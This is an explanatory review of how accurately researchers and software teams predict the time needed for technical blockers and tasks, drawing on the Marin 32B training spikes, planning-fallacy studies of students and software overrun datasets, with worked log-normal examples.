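# How well researchers predict the time needed to clear technical blockers

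## What is being predicted and how the error is measured

A technical blocker is a technical problem that a research or engineering team must solve before its project can proceed. Teams predict how long such problems will take when they plan a paper, schedule a release or decide whether to spend another month on a line of work. Forecasters do the same on a larger scale when they estimate how soon AI systems could take over the research that produces better AI systems. People tend to finish their own large projects late, but many AI milestones have arrived earlier than forecasters expected. Comparing such cases requires care because two people who both say "ten days" may be predicting different things.

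### A blocker and a routine task

Marin, a project that trains language models in public, ran into a blocker in the summer of 2025 while training a model with 32 billion parameters. The training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, should fall smoothly, but in this run it kept jumping. According to the *Marin 32B Retrospective*, the team first capped the gradient (the correction that each batch of text suggests) at a fifth of the old limit. When that failed, the team clipped unusually large updates to the model, then skipped them altogether. At best, the spikes softened. Some outsiders said the run was doomed, and others said it was fine. Then the loss spiked and did not settle back. *Marin 32B Spike Fixing*, a separate note from Marin, says "I dunno why" about the cause.

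The team rebuilt the internal state of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, but the spikes returned after a few thousand steps. A different optimizer seemed to work for a while, then failed too. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), a condensed account of the same run, summarizes these attempts as "Nothing helped." The team finally fixed the problem with QK-Norm, a change to the model's architecture that keeps certain internal values from growing too large. The spikes disappeared, and the loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens (word fragments) of further training.

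The same run also included a routine task. When one generation of chips became scarce, the team moved to an older one, which required a small adjustment to how the software used memory. An engineer could have listed the steps in advance and estimated the time for each. No such list existed for the spikes. Each attempted fix was fairly ordinary work, but nobody knew how many attempts there would be. Past experience did not help either. The Marin team knew about QK-Norm from the start but left it out because two earlier runs, one smaller and one larger, had been stable without it.

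Diagnosis is slow partly because each attempt gives a noisy result. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), two of four runs that differed only in their random seed diverged, and the other two stayed stable. If half of all runs would stay stable anyway, one stable run after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. The researchers repeated each experiment with 20 seeds, which a team with one expensive run can hardly do. Warning signs are also unreliable. Large gradients preceded many of Marin's spikes, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, estimated the chance of a spike at each step and found that gradient size gave little warning.

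Some blockers are not visible when the estimate is made. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models whose loss curves were almost the same for most of training, until the model with the higher learning rate (larger updates) saw its loss turn upward and never recover. A schedule drawn up at the start of such a run would not include time for the repair. The researchers traced these failures to rounding error in the model's output layer and noted that the usual fixes, such as returning to an earlier checkpoint or skipping the data near a spike, do not remove the cause.

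### Hours worked and days passed

Effort is the working hours that people spend on a task. Elapsed time is the calendar time from start to finish, including waiting and interruptions. The two can differ by a large factor. For over two years, people training the small language model GPT-2 reported that the loss suddenly exploded when they combined 16-bit arithmetic with flash attention, a memory-saving way to compute one part of the model. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, found the cause by elimination. They replayed one fixed sequence of data so that the failure recurred every time, then traced it to a single layer, to a single term in the calculation, and finally to rounding errors that were biased in one direction and so accumulated instead of cancelling. A small change to the algorithm stopped the explosion.

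The elapsed time was more than two years. Nobody recorded the effort, which was probably a small fraction of that. The two measures can differ widely, since forty hours of work spread over three months can match an effort estimate exactly and still put a project far behind schedule. The finishing point is also debatable. Users could always avoid the failure by going back to standard attention or to 32-bit arithmetic, with some loss of efficiency. The blocker ended on the day the workaround went in for users who accepted that loss, but lasted until 2025 for those who needed the efficiency. So a prediction needs a unit and a definition of "cleared" before anyone can score it.

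### Estimates, targets and promises

McConnell, in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, distinguishes estimates, targets and commitments, which managers often confuse. An estimate is a prediction of how long the work will take. A target is what the business would like, such as a version to show at a trade show in May. A commitment is a promise to deliver something of a stated quality by a certain date, and it may be more ambitious or more cautious than the estimate. A missed target is weak evidence of anyone's ability to predict, because the person who set it may never have expected it to be met.

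Genuine estimates differ too, because the possible outcomes form a distribution and people pick different points on it. Jørgensen, in *Communication of software cost estimates*, gives the example of a project whose most likely effort is 90–110 person-months, whose median is 110–130, and which has an 85% chance of needing no more than some figure between 130 and 150. Three people could agree on that whole distribution and still report three different numbers. Jørgensen asked 423 software developers, who had just estimated four tasks, what they had meant by their figures:

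| What the developer meant | Share |
|---|---|
| Hours needed if few or no problems arise | 37% |
| Most likely hours | 27% |
| Median: as likely to need more as less | 5% |
| Hours they were unlikely to exceed | 9% |
| Something else, or hard to say | 22% |

Scoring these figures as medians will show overruns that the developers themselves would have expected. What developers mean by an estimate may also depend on how difficult the task is. In a second study, Jørgensen had 42 companies estimate a simple system and a complex one. For the complex system, 36% gave a figure they thought they had more than an 80% chance of exceeding, compared with 28% for the simple system. That gap is only three or four companies, so it is weak evidence, but if the same is true in research, estimates for the hardest problems might be the most idealised.

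Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005), in *Software effort estimation terminology*, show how mixing different kinds of estimate distorts the measured error. In one Norwegian software organisation, projects with an estimate of the most likely effort overran it by 11% on average, while projects whose estimate included a safety buffer came in 8% under. With the buffers removed, the second group had overrun by about 10%, so the buffers accounted for nearly all of the difference between the groups. Changes in the work also distort the measured error. One project's overrun fell from 50% to 10% once the researchers allowed for functions added during the project. Cutting work can hide an overrun, as on a project one of the three researchers had worked on, which was two weeks behind schedule but met its deadline because the team cut the testing. A research team can similarly hide an overrun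 by declaring a blocker cleared when the fix only half works.

### Scoring a prediction

The overrun ratio is the actual time divided by the estimated time. A ratio of 1 means the estimate was exact, and 2 means the task took twice as long as predicted. Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the ratio, or plot the ratio on a logarithmic scale, because averaging plain ratios gives overruns too much weight. For example, if one task takes half its estimate and another takes double, the errors are equally large in opposite directions, but the ratios 0.5 and 2 average to 1.25, which looks like a tendency to run late. Their natural logarithms, −0.69 and +0.69, average to zero.

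Over many tasks, the average of the log ratio gives the bias, and its standard deviation gives the scatter. Someone who always takes 1.5 times as long as predicted has a bias but no scatter, and can correct future estimates by multiplying them by 1.5. No multiplier will help someone whose estimates are too low by a factor of two half the time and too high by a factor of two the other half, because the bias is already zero and all the error is scatter.

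Estimators can express their uncertainty by giving a prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual time with a stated probability. The hit rate is the share of intervals that do contain it. For 90% intervals, the hit rate should be about 90%, and a much lower rate usually means the intervals were too narrow. Estimators can easily get a high hit rate by giving very wide intervals, so the width matters too.

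### Why the average runs past the middle

A task cannot take less than zero time, but there is no upper limit on how long it can take. Delays also tend to multiply. If each test takes twice as long as planned and the team needs three times as many tests, the work takes six times as long. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a sum of many separate influences tends towards a normal distribution. Completion times are therefore often roughly log-normal, which means that their logarithms are normally distributed. The times themselves have a long right tail, which pulls the mean above the median.

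Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, shows the effect with a task estimated at one week that is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks. The median is one week, as estimated, but the mean is 1.17 weeks. In a set of real software estimates that Bernhardsson examined, the median ratio of actual to estimated time was exactly 1, but the mean was 1.81, and the work took far more time in total than the sum of the estimates.

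Suppose a researcher predicts that a blocker will take 10 days to clear, and that the researcher's overrun ratio on problems of this kind is log-normal, with a median of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.7 for its logarithm (σ). The mean of a log-normal distribution is its median times e^(σ²/2), and its 90th percentile is its median times e^(1.28σ).

| Point on the distribution | Calculation | Days |
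|---|---|---|
| Most likely time | 12 × e^(−0.49) | 7.4 |
| Median | 10 × 1.2 | 12 |
| Mean | 12 × e^(0.245) | 15.3 |
| 90th percentile | 12 × e^(0.90) | 29.4 |

The blocker has about a 40% chance of being cleared within the estimated 10 days. A calibrated 90% interval would run from about 4 to 38 days. Clearing ten such blockers one after another would take 153 days on average, against a plan of 100. Of the 53 extra days, 20 come from the researcher's bias and 33 from the skew, so a plan based on unbiased medians would still be well short.

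The skew also means that the least understood task accounts for most of a plan's expected time. Bernhardsson adds up three tasks, each with a median of one week, with σ values of 0.5, 1 and 2. The expected total is about 10 weeks, and the most uncertain task accounts for more than 7 of them. A blocker with an unknown cause is similarly uncertain, so it adds far more to the expected total than the routine tasks around it.

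The log-normal shape is an approximation and is least reliable in the tail. When Bernhardsson allowed σ to vary from task to task, the fitted curve had a 99th percentile of 32 times the estimate and an infinite mean. This may mean that some tasks are close to impossible. The fit used a single dataset, which Bernhardsson doubts is representative of software work in general, so the figure of 32 deserves little weight, and less than the broader doubt about the tail.

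### Tasks that nobody finished

Some blockers are still unresolved when the data is collected, either because the team gave up or because it is still working on them. Statisticians call such a case a censored observation. It shows only that clearing the blocker takes more time than the team spent on it.

Leaving these cases out makes estimates look more accurate than they are. In the example above, if the team abandons any blocker still open after 20 days, it will give up on about 23% of them. The ones it finishes will have a median of 9.8 days and a mean of 10.2. Because the record then excludes every blocker that would have taken longer than 20 days, an estimate of 10 days looks almost perfect, though the true median is 12 days and the true mean is above 15.

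If the abandoned blockers stay in the list as "more than 20 days", the median is 12 again. Recovering the mean requires an assumption about the tail, because the mean depends on how long the abandoned blockers would have taken. *A statistical framework for analyzing the duration of software projects* borrows its approach from biostatistics, where researchers study lifetimes and often have to stop before every patient has died. These methods use the time taken for each finished task, and for each unfinished task the probability of lasting longer than the time already spent. The usual versions assume that the decision to stop is unrelated to how much work was left. A fixed 20-day limit satisfies that assumption, but research teams often violate it because they tend to quit the problems that look worst, and then even the corrected estimates are too short.

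Giving up on a project can be the right decision, and Bernhardsson (2022), in *σ-driven project management*, uses the same log-normal model to examine when a team should do so. But sensible quitting removes the cases that would reveal the worst predictions, and published data seldom include them. According to Shape of Code's *multiple estimates for the same project* (2021), the only public data on how software projects revise their schedules cover 882 estimates from 121 projects, all of which were completed.

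Records are even scarcer for research blockers. Hardly anyone forecasts how long such a problem will take, works on it to the end, and publishes both the forecast and the actual time. Marin logged its spikes in training steps and tokens, rather than comparing hours spent with a forecast, and the flash-attention failure has a public history but no prediction to compare it with. The closest substitutes all differ from research blockers in some way. Thesis writers have predicted when they would finish long and uncertain projects, though much of a thesis is ordinary writing. Software teams keep the most complete logs, but mostly of tasks whose steps they already knew. People who replicate machine-learning papers face real technical problems, but they know that someone has already reported the result. The tasks that researchers use to measure AI agents have reliable timings, but someone has usually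 already found a solution.

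## Thesis writers and other people predicting their own finishing times

The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that one's own task will finish sooner than similar past tasks did. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Department of Defense, described scientists and writers as notoriously prone to it, even after missing many schedules. They gave no figures for either group, and the only measured case they cited was of engineers who underestimated how long power station repairs would take.

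Kahneman and Tversky argued that planners rely on singular information about the case at hand, such as the steps in the plan and the people available, and neglect distributional information about how long similar projects took. This pushes estimates down because a plan can go wrong in many ways. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If a project faces ten independent risks of 10% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 65%, but a planner who goes through the steps sees ten things that will probably go right. Adding a margin for delays is seldom enough, because people stay close to their original figure.

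As a remedy, they proposed asking how long such projects usually take. That requires records of similar projects, which are scarce for some problems. Their example was predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia would be found.

### The honours theses

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student gave a best guess of the submission date, along with dates assuming everything went as well as it possibly could and as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

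| | Best case | Best guess | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted days | 27.4 | 33.9 | 48.6 |
| Mean actual days | 55.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Students who finished by that date | 10.8% | 29.7% | 48.7% |
| Mean error in either direction, in days | 28.2 | 22.6 | 23.2 |
| Correlation with actual days | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

On average, the theses took 1.64 times as long as the students' best guesses, and just over half the students missed even their worst-case date. The true average was longer still, because this average excludes four students who had not submitted two semesters later. The predictions were still informative, since students who named later dates generally finished later.

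The gap between 33.9 and 55.5 days is weaker evidence of optimism than it looks. A cluster of students finished within five or ten days of their guess, while a long tail finished very late. Suppose that no student was optimistic, that completion times were log-normal with a σ of 0.53, and that every student correctly reported the single most likely date. About 30% would then finish on time, and the average thesis would take 1.52 times as long as predicted. Both figures are close to the real ones.

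The worst-case dates are harder to explain this way, and so are the confidence ratings in a second study. Buehler and colleagues asked 104 undergraduates to name one piece of coursework and one other job, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. The students expected the coursework to take 5.8 days and the other jobs 5.0, but the coursework took 10.7 days and the other jobs 9.2. On average they were 74% sure of meeting their coursework dates, but only 37% of them did. Students who knew they were giving a most likely date, with a large chance of missing it, should not have been 74% sure of meeting it. They were probably not trying to impress anyone either, since those who knew the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as the others.

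### Plans and past experience

In a third study, 78 students spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder while predicting when they would finish a school project. About 71% of their thoughts were about their plans for the work and how it would go, and 3% were about possible problems. Another 7% were about past projects, nearly all of which had gone well. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's account, but what people say aloud doesn't fully show how they predict. The students' predictions followed their deadlines closely (a correlation of 0.87), yet only 15% of their thoughts were about deadlines. Students who finished on time were also not significantly more likely to have mentioned the past.

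Most of the students could describe a time when they had missed their own prediction, but they blamed causes that seemed temporary and specific to that project. They gave more lasting reasons when a friend had been late. People who explain their delays this way can know their record and still see no reason to use it when predicting the next task.

Buehler and colleagues then tested whether they could get students to use their past finishing times when making predictions. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer logged when each student finished. A control group predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished similar assignments. A third group recalled the same thing, worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they followed that pattern, and described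 a plausible way that could happen.

| | Control | Recall only | Recall and connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by predicted time | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Mean error in either direction, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Recalling the past made no significant difference on its own. Connecting it to the tutorial removed the bias but did not change the average size of the errors, because some students now predicted dates that were too late, offsetting those who still predicted dates that were too early. The exercise may also have worked for an unintended reason: it made students imagine events going more slowly, which might make anyone more cautious even without the memories.

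The tutorial took an hour of work, but the students took almost a week to finish it, so their errors came mostly from misjudging when they would get round to it. These errors are weak evidence of how well they could judge the work itself. The thesis writers also predicted elapsed time, and nobody recorded how many hours they worked.

### Predictions by someone else

For their last study the researchers recruited 123 new students as observers and matched each one to a student from the control group. The observers knew the assignment, the deadline and the date the other student had predicted. Some also saw that student's plans, some saw how early the student usually finished, and some saw both. The control students took an average of 6.8 days to finish the tutorial. They had predicted 5.5 days, which was 1.3 too few, and the observers predicted 8.5, which was 1.7 too many. Counting errors in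 either direction, the observers were off by an average of 2.7 days and the students by 1.8, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the reason is that observers pay more attention to the record. Almost half mentioned the other student's past, compared with 2% of the students doing the work. They were also about four times as likely to mention things that could go wrong. But observers who saw only the plans still predicted 8.0 days, so knowing the record accounts for a small part of the gap. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the students were working out how to finish, while the observers were judging whether someone else's prediction was believable and did not know enough about that person's week to build a detailed plan.

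### Whether people misremember

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie offered a rival explanation in a 2005 review. They proposed that people do consult the past but remember tasks as shorter than they were, so predictions based on those memories are too short.

Two experiments by Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, support this. Remembered and predicted times were biased to a similar degree, and experience with the task and a delay before estimating affected both in the same way. People did not underestimate the time a task would take when it was new to them. That result is hard to reconcile with the planning fallacy, since someone with no experience of a task has little to go on except a plan and should be at least as optimistic as someone who has done it before. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008), in *Correcting Memory Improves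 Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, gave people real durations before they predicted. Accuracy improved in all three experiments, including one in which people at places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades learned only how long others had taken on average. At Waterloo, students who worked from their own recollections became less biased but no more accurate. The results may differ because measured times are better information than memories, though the tasks differed too.

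The Waterloo students' memories also don't fit this explanation. They recalled usually finishing assignments about a day before the deadline, but they finished the tutorial several days before it was due, so predictions based on memory would have been too late. Forsyth and Burt (2006), in *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation*, add that people are often good at recalling how long events lasted, and cite a study in which people's estimates were still accurate when they gave them again ten years later.

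The two explanations may apply to different predictions. Misremembering could affect estimates for familiar tasks that take minutes. It is less likely to explain the thesis predictions, since few of the students would have written a thesis before.

### Short tasks and long ones

Forsyth and Burt took the 35 comparisons of predicted and actual time from the 2005 review and sorted them by how long the task took.

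| Actual time | Comparisons | Underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 18 | 10 (56%) |
| 2.4 to 16.8 hours | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| 1 to 55.5 days | 13 | 11 (85%) |

(The reported total of underestimates is 25, but the reported subtotals add up to 24.) For tasks under an hour, the split is close to even. But the table does not isolate the effect of task length. The 55.5 days at the top of the range is elapsed time for the Waterloo theses, whereas the time spent on a ten-minute laboratory task is nearly all effort. Long tasks may look worse partly because people have to predict when they will be able to work as well as how much work the task needs.

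Rounding explains some of the overestimates. People tend to give short times in multiples of five minutes, so they might estimate five minutes for a three-minute errand. Rounding on this scale cannot explain why a thesis is three weeks late. When Forsyth and Burt had 40 students schedule and carry out small office jobs, such as proofreading three pages, most estimates were round numbers and too long. Estimating three jobs as a single block was more accurate because the students rounded only once.

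The pattern also appears among tasks of only 1 to 15 minutes. *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (2008) found that people tended to overestimate the duration of tasks under two minutes and underestimate that of the long ones, both when remembering the tasks and when predicting them.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, summarize their earlier review of studies from many fields. The typical average error was 20–30%, and they found no general tendency to predict too little or too much time, although software projects of at least 100 hours had a median overrun of about 20%. They warn against concluding that people are unbiased in ordinary life, because laboratory tasks are short and contain few surprises, and participants complete whatever they are given. Outside the laboratory, people are more likely to start a job they have underestimated, and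 the jobs they judged correctly and declined leave no record. A 20% median overrun is also much milder than the thesis figures. *Backward planning* lists later studies that found underestimation in personal, academic and work tasks, but it distinguishes underestimation from the planning fallacy, which also requires people to know that similar tasks took longer.

### Regression towards the mean

Long tasks can appear underestimated even when nobody is optimistic. Suppose twenty people each predict 10 hours for the same job, and by luck half take 5 hours and half take 20. An analyst who sorts the jobs by actual time will find that the "long" ones took twice their estimate and the "short" ones half. Sorting by estimated time instead can make long tasks appear overestimated. If the job always takes 10 hours and the guesses vary between 5 and 20, the jobs with large estimates finish early.

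Published findings on project costs differ in this way. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham, in *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error*, found that studies measuring size by actual cost reported larger overruns on larger projects, while studies measuring it by estimated cost reported overruns that stayed the same or shrank as size increased. They attribute the pattern partly to this statistical effect.

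Good forecasting produces the same pattern, with long tasks running late and short ones finishing early. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that when impressions are unreliable, the best prediction lies between one's impression and the average for tasks of that kind. If the average is 10 days and half the variation in a person's impressions is noise, the best prediction is halfway between 10 days and the impression. Tasks that take 30 days will then get predictions of 20 on average, and tasks that take 2 days will get predictions of 6. No other rule based on the same impressions would have a smaller average error.

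Regression cannot make a whole set of tasks late if the predictor uses the right average. The theses were late as a group, so regression towards the right average does not fully explain the delays. Students may have compared the thesis with ordinary coursework, which rarely takes as long, and so pulled their estimates towards a figure that was too low. That would be an error about which tasks are comparable, and researchers cannot tell it apart from optimism using the thesis data.

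### From theses to research blockers

A thesis is in some ways easier to predict than a technical blocker. Students know what a finished thesis looks like, others have completed one before them, and those at Waterloo were already near the end. Kahneman and Tversky's argument about overlooked risks applies to each attempt at clearing a blocker, but the Marin team also didn't know how many attempts it would need, and the thesis data include no similar uncertainty. On the other hand, students have to fit a thesis around other courses, while a researcher may work on a blocker full time and avoid that source of delay. The ratio of 1.64 could therefore be too low or too high for blockers, so it is a poor guide to them.

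The effect of deadlines on students also transfers poorly to technical blockers. The thesis course had no external deadline, but many students in the second study had one for their coursework. They predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days, the work was due in 12.9, and they finished in 11.0. Their finishing times correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82), but their predictions did so only weakly (0.23). A deadline can make students write an essay they already know how to write, but it can't produce an idea that a research team lacks. A team that reaches its deadline with the blocker still open has to postpone, give up or accept a partial fix.

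The finding that people do not underestimate new tasks probably doesn't apply to research blockers, even though every blocker is new in some respect, because a new task in an experiment still has a solution that people can reach within the session. Researchers also choose their problems, and are more likely to take on a blocker that looks quick. *Analyzing and interpreting software development cost estimation error* separates a person's skill at estimating from several other influences, including this kind of selection and error that no estimator could avoid. A lab's chosen blockers may run late partly because of how the lab chose them, even if its estimates across all the problems it considered were unbiased.

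## Software projects and the tasks inside them

Software companies constantly estimate work and often log the hours it takes, so their records are far larger than any collection of student theses. Surveys found that most projects overran, but in a dataset of 4,677 projects, 60% cost no more than estimated, and a few extreme overruns raised the average. At one company, single tasks overran and underran about equally often, while at another more than half ran over. A technical blocker can be a single difficult task or the reason a whole project stalls.

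### What surveys of projects found

*A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, by Moløkken and Jørgensen, compared ten surveys first published between 1984 and 2002. Between 60% and 80% of projects overran their planned effort or schedule, and the average overrun in effort or cost was 30–40%. Moløkken's doctoral thesis, *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects* (Moløkken-Østvold, 2004), puts the average schedule overrun lower, at 20–25%. Effort may overrun more than schedule because a team can add people or work longer days to limit delays.

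None of the ten surveys drew a random sample, and response rates, where reported, ranged from 23% to 51%. Managers were also describing their own projects and may have played down the overruns. A later Norwegian survey for the thesis used interviews instead of postal questionnaires and got a similar result. In that survey, 76% of projects overran their effort estimates, and the average overrun was 41%. Overruns averaged 67% on projects for public bodies and 21% on projects for private clients.

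Jørgensen (2014), in *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, reports an average overrun of about 30%, with no clear improvement since the 1980s. He attributes much of the overrun to clients choosing the cheapest bid. In-house projects, which involve no bidding, show no general tendency to overrun and sometimes tend to come in under the estimate.

Bidding can cause overruns even if every bidder is unbiased. Suppose five firms estimate the same job, and the logarithms of their estimates scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest of the five will typically be about 30% too low, so if the lowest bid wins, the job will overrun by about 40%.

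### The Standish figures

The most famous figure for software overruns is much higher. It comes from the 1994 *Chaos Report*, for which the Standish Group, an American consultancy, surveyed IT executives. People have quoted the report's average cost overrun as either 89% or 189%. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold examined the figure in a paper included in the thesis.

Standish describes the result inconsistently across its publications. In one it says that projects overran their estimates by 189%, and in another that they cost 189% of their estimates, which is an overrun of 89%. The two researchers recalculated the average overrun from the report's breakdown and got about 89%. They also looked at 50 web documents that cited the figure, and half used each reading.

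Even 89% is more than double what other surveys found. Standish left successful projects out of the average, but these were only 16% of the total, too few to explain the gap. The sampling is a more likely reason, since Standish later wrote that it had asked executives "to share failure stories". The questionnaire also seems to have had no option for projects that finished under budget. Standish would not explain its methods, saying doing so would be like giving away its business.

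Later editions reported average overruns of 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998 and 43% in 2002. The industry is unlikely to have halved its overruns in two years, and Jørgensen thinks Standish moved to a more representative sample. Without the company's data nobody can prove the 1994 figure wrong, but 30–40% has much better support. The inflated figure has also done some harm. For example, a report on one project described its 146% overrun as not so bad because the industry average was 189%.

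### A few extreme overruns

Larger datasets suggest that an average overrun of 30% comes from a few projects that cost several times their budget while most finish near it, rather than from most projects running about 30% over. In *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2013) analysed 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. One in six overran its budget by 200% on average and its schedule by almost 70%. Those projects alone add 33 percentage points to the average cost overrun, so the other five-sixths must have finished about 8% under budget on average. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) report that the typical project in a sample of 1,355 public-sector projects had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than expected.

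The fullest data come from Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, who had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects. The median overrun ratio was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. The paper says that 26.5% of observations had a ratio above 2, but Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023), in *Author's clarification*, explain that this is a share of the projects that overran. As a share of all projects it is 11%:

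| Actual cost ÷ estimated cost | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 2,807 | 60% |
| Between 1 and 2 | 1,375 | 29% |
| More than 2 | 495 | 11% |

Above 2, the ratio of actual to estimated cost follows a power law, and the chance of exceeding a ratio x falls in proportion to x^(−1.3). Each doubling of the ratio cuts the number of projects above it by a factor of about 2.5. On this curve, projects that more than double their estimates cost 8.7 times the estimate on average, while the other 89% cost almost exactly what their planners expected. The projects that more than double their estimates account for about half of the overall mean ratio of 1.8. The worst case was a small customisation job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

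A log-normal curve fitted these costs significantly worse than the power law did. With a median of 1 and a σ of 0.7, it would put about one project in 2,000 above ten times its estimate, while the power law puts about one in 77 above that level. The log-normal curve that planners use for convenience is therefore least reliable for estimating how bad an overrun could get.

Extreme overruns are rarer for time than for money. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' sample of 962 projects with schedule data, each doubling of the overrun ratio cuts the number of projects by a factor of about five. For effort the factor is about three, but this estimate is rough because it comes from only 158 projects.

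### Intervals that are too narrow, and anchors

Planners could allow for bad outcomes by giving a range, but their ranges are usually too narrow. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) reports that intervals estimators gave as 90% certain contained the actual effort only 60–70% of the time. If the errors are roughly log-normal and the intervals are centred correctly, they would need to be 1.6 to 2 times as wide on a logarithmic scale to reach 90%. An interval of 50–200 hours would become at least 33–300 hours, and perhaps 26–390. Estimators may avoid such wide ranges partly because few managers would welcome them.

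Jørgensen recommends that companies calculate the range of likely effort from the errors in past estimates instead of asking experts for a minimum and a maximum. Some standard planning methods make the problem worse, because they compute the planned effort from the expert's minimum, maximum and most likely value. To follow Jørgensen's advice, a research team would need a log of its past predictions, which few teams keep.

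Estimates also drift towards any number the estimator has just heard, an effect called anchoring. Jørgensen and Grimstad asked developers whether they had written more or less than N lines of code per hour on their last project. Varying N between 1 and 200 changed the average answer by 72 lines per hour. The arbitrary number swayed the developers even though they were describing work they had already done, and people estimating future work have less experience to draw on.

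The anchor for an estimate is often a budget or the date a client hopes for. Even a request to estimate a "small and simple project" can lower the estimate. Jørgensen found no reliable way to undo an anchor's effect once someone has seen it, so the best protection is to collect estimates before anyone mentions the deadline.

### Estimates for single tasks

One of the largest public records of task estimates comes from Software in Partnership (SiP), a company that built insurance software. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) describes 10,266 estimates that 22 developers made there between 2004 and 2014. Most of the tasks were small, and developers finished about half of all tasks on the day they started them.

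*Monitoring Effort Overruns in Software Maintenance* (Pluutus, 2026), a Leiden University thesis, analyses 1,623 client-requested changes from a more recent record, which covers five years of maintenance work at the IT company Netcompany. The SiP shares in the table come from *Over/under estimation factor for ‘most estimates’* (2022), a post on Jones's blog, Shape of Code.

| | SiP | Netcompany |
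|---|---|---|
| Finished tasks | 8,252 | 1,623 |
| Took exactly the estimated time | 37% | 15.3% |
| Took longer | 30% | 53.4% |
| Took less time | 33% | 31.4% |

About 68% of the SiP tasks took within a factor of two of their estimates, and 95% within a factor of four. Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) reports similar figures for most short-task datasets. *The CESAW dataset* (Nichols and Jones, 2021) analyses 45 projects and reports larger errors, with 95% of tasks taking between a tenth of the estimate and 6.5 times it. A factor of two for 68% of tasks corresponds to a σ of about 0.7, the value assumed earlier for the ten-day blocker. That example therefore assumed that the researcher's estimates scatter about as much as a developer's do for a few hours of familiar work, but a real blocker is probably less predictable.

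The 37% of estimates at SiP that were exact are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem. Staff had to account for seven hours every day, and most entered their hours in the evening without having used a timer. Someone who had estimated an hour and spent roughly an hour would probably log an hour. At Netcompany, developers estimated in whole hours but often logged quarter and half hours, so exact matches were rarer. Counting estimates within 15 minutes of the logged time as exact raises the Netcompany share only to 16.6%, and a margin of two hours raises it to 38.5%.

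Task times in the SiP data are skewed, as expected. When developers estimated one hour, the median task took one hour but the mean was about 1.4 hours. Long estimates tended to be too high instead, and tasks estimated at 100 hours took 63 hours on average. Sorting tasks by their estimates can produce this pattern by itself, as it did with the identical ten-hour jobs described earlier, so the pattern is weak evidence that developers are cautious about large tasks.

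Developers at SiP did not become more accurate at estimating with practice. Jones suggests that they may have got faster at the work and lowered their estimates to match, which would leave the error unchanged. Cullum thinks they learned to keep clients happy rather than to estimate accurately. After some painful overruns, the team began adding 5–20% to its estimates, and once the product entered its support phase, overestimates became more common than accurate estimates.

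Better information before estimating may help more than practice. Shape of Code's *Task implementation time with/without LLM access* (2026) presents 4,271 task records from Kultrix, a Ukrainian product studio. Kultrix's estimates were visibly closer to the logged times than SiP's. The studio's head, Oleksandr Padura, credits the clickable prototypes that the team builds with a coding agent and shows to the client before estimating. The team has dealt with some of the unknowns by then, so part of the gain may come from estimating later. The nearest equivalent for a research blocker is a small pilot experiment before anyone commits to a date.

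### How modest errors become large overruns

Errors on single tasks should partly cancel when a project adds them up. Take a project of 100 tasks, each with a median of one hour and a σ of 0.7. If the errors are independent, the project will take about 127 hours on average, with a standard deviation of only about 10 hours. The average is above 100 hours because the errors are skewed toward overruns. An overrun of roughly 27% is then almost certain, and a doubling is practically impossible. The 27% is close to the average overrun in the surveys, but independent errors cannot explain the 11% of projects that cost more than twice their estimates.

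Errors with a common cause can make large project overruns more common. Suppose half the variance in the logarithms comes from something that affects every task in a project equally, such as poor documentation or an unsuitable framework. Each task is exactly as predictable as before, and the average project still takes 127 hours, but about 12% of projects now take more than twice their estimates. The choice of half is arbitrary, so the closeness to 11% means little. Even a complete log of single tasks can therefore look reassuring while the projects containing them are at serious risk.

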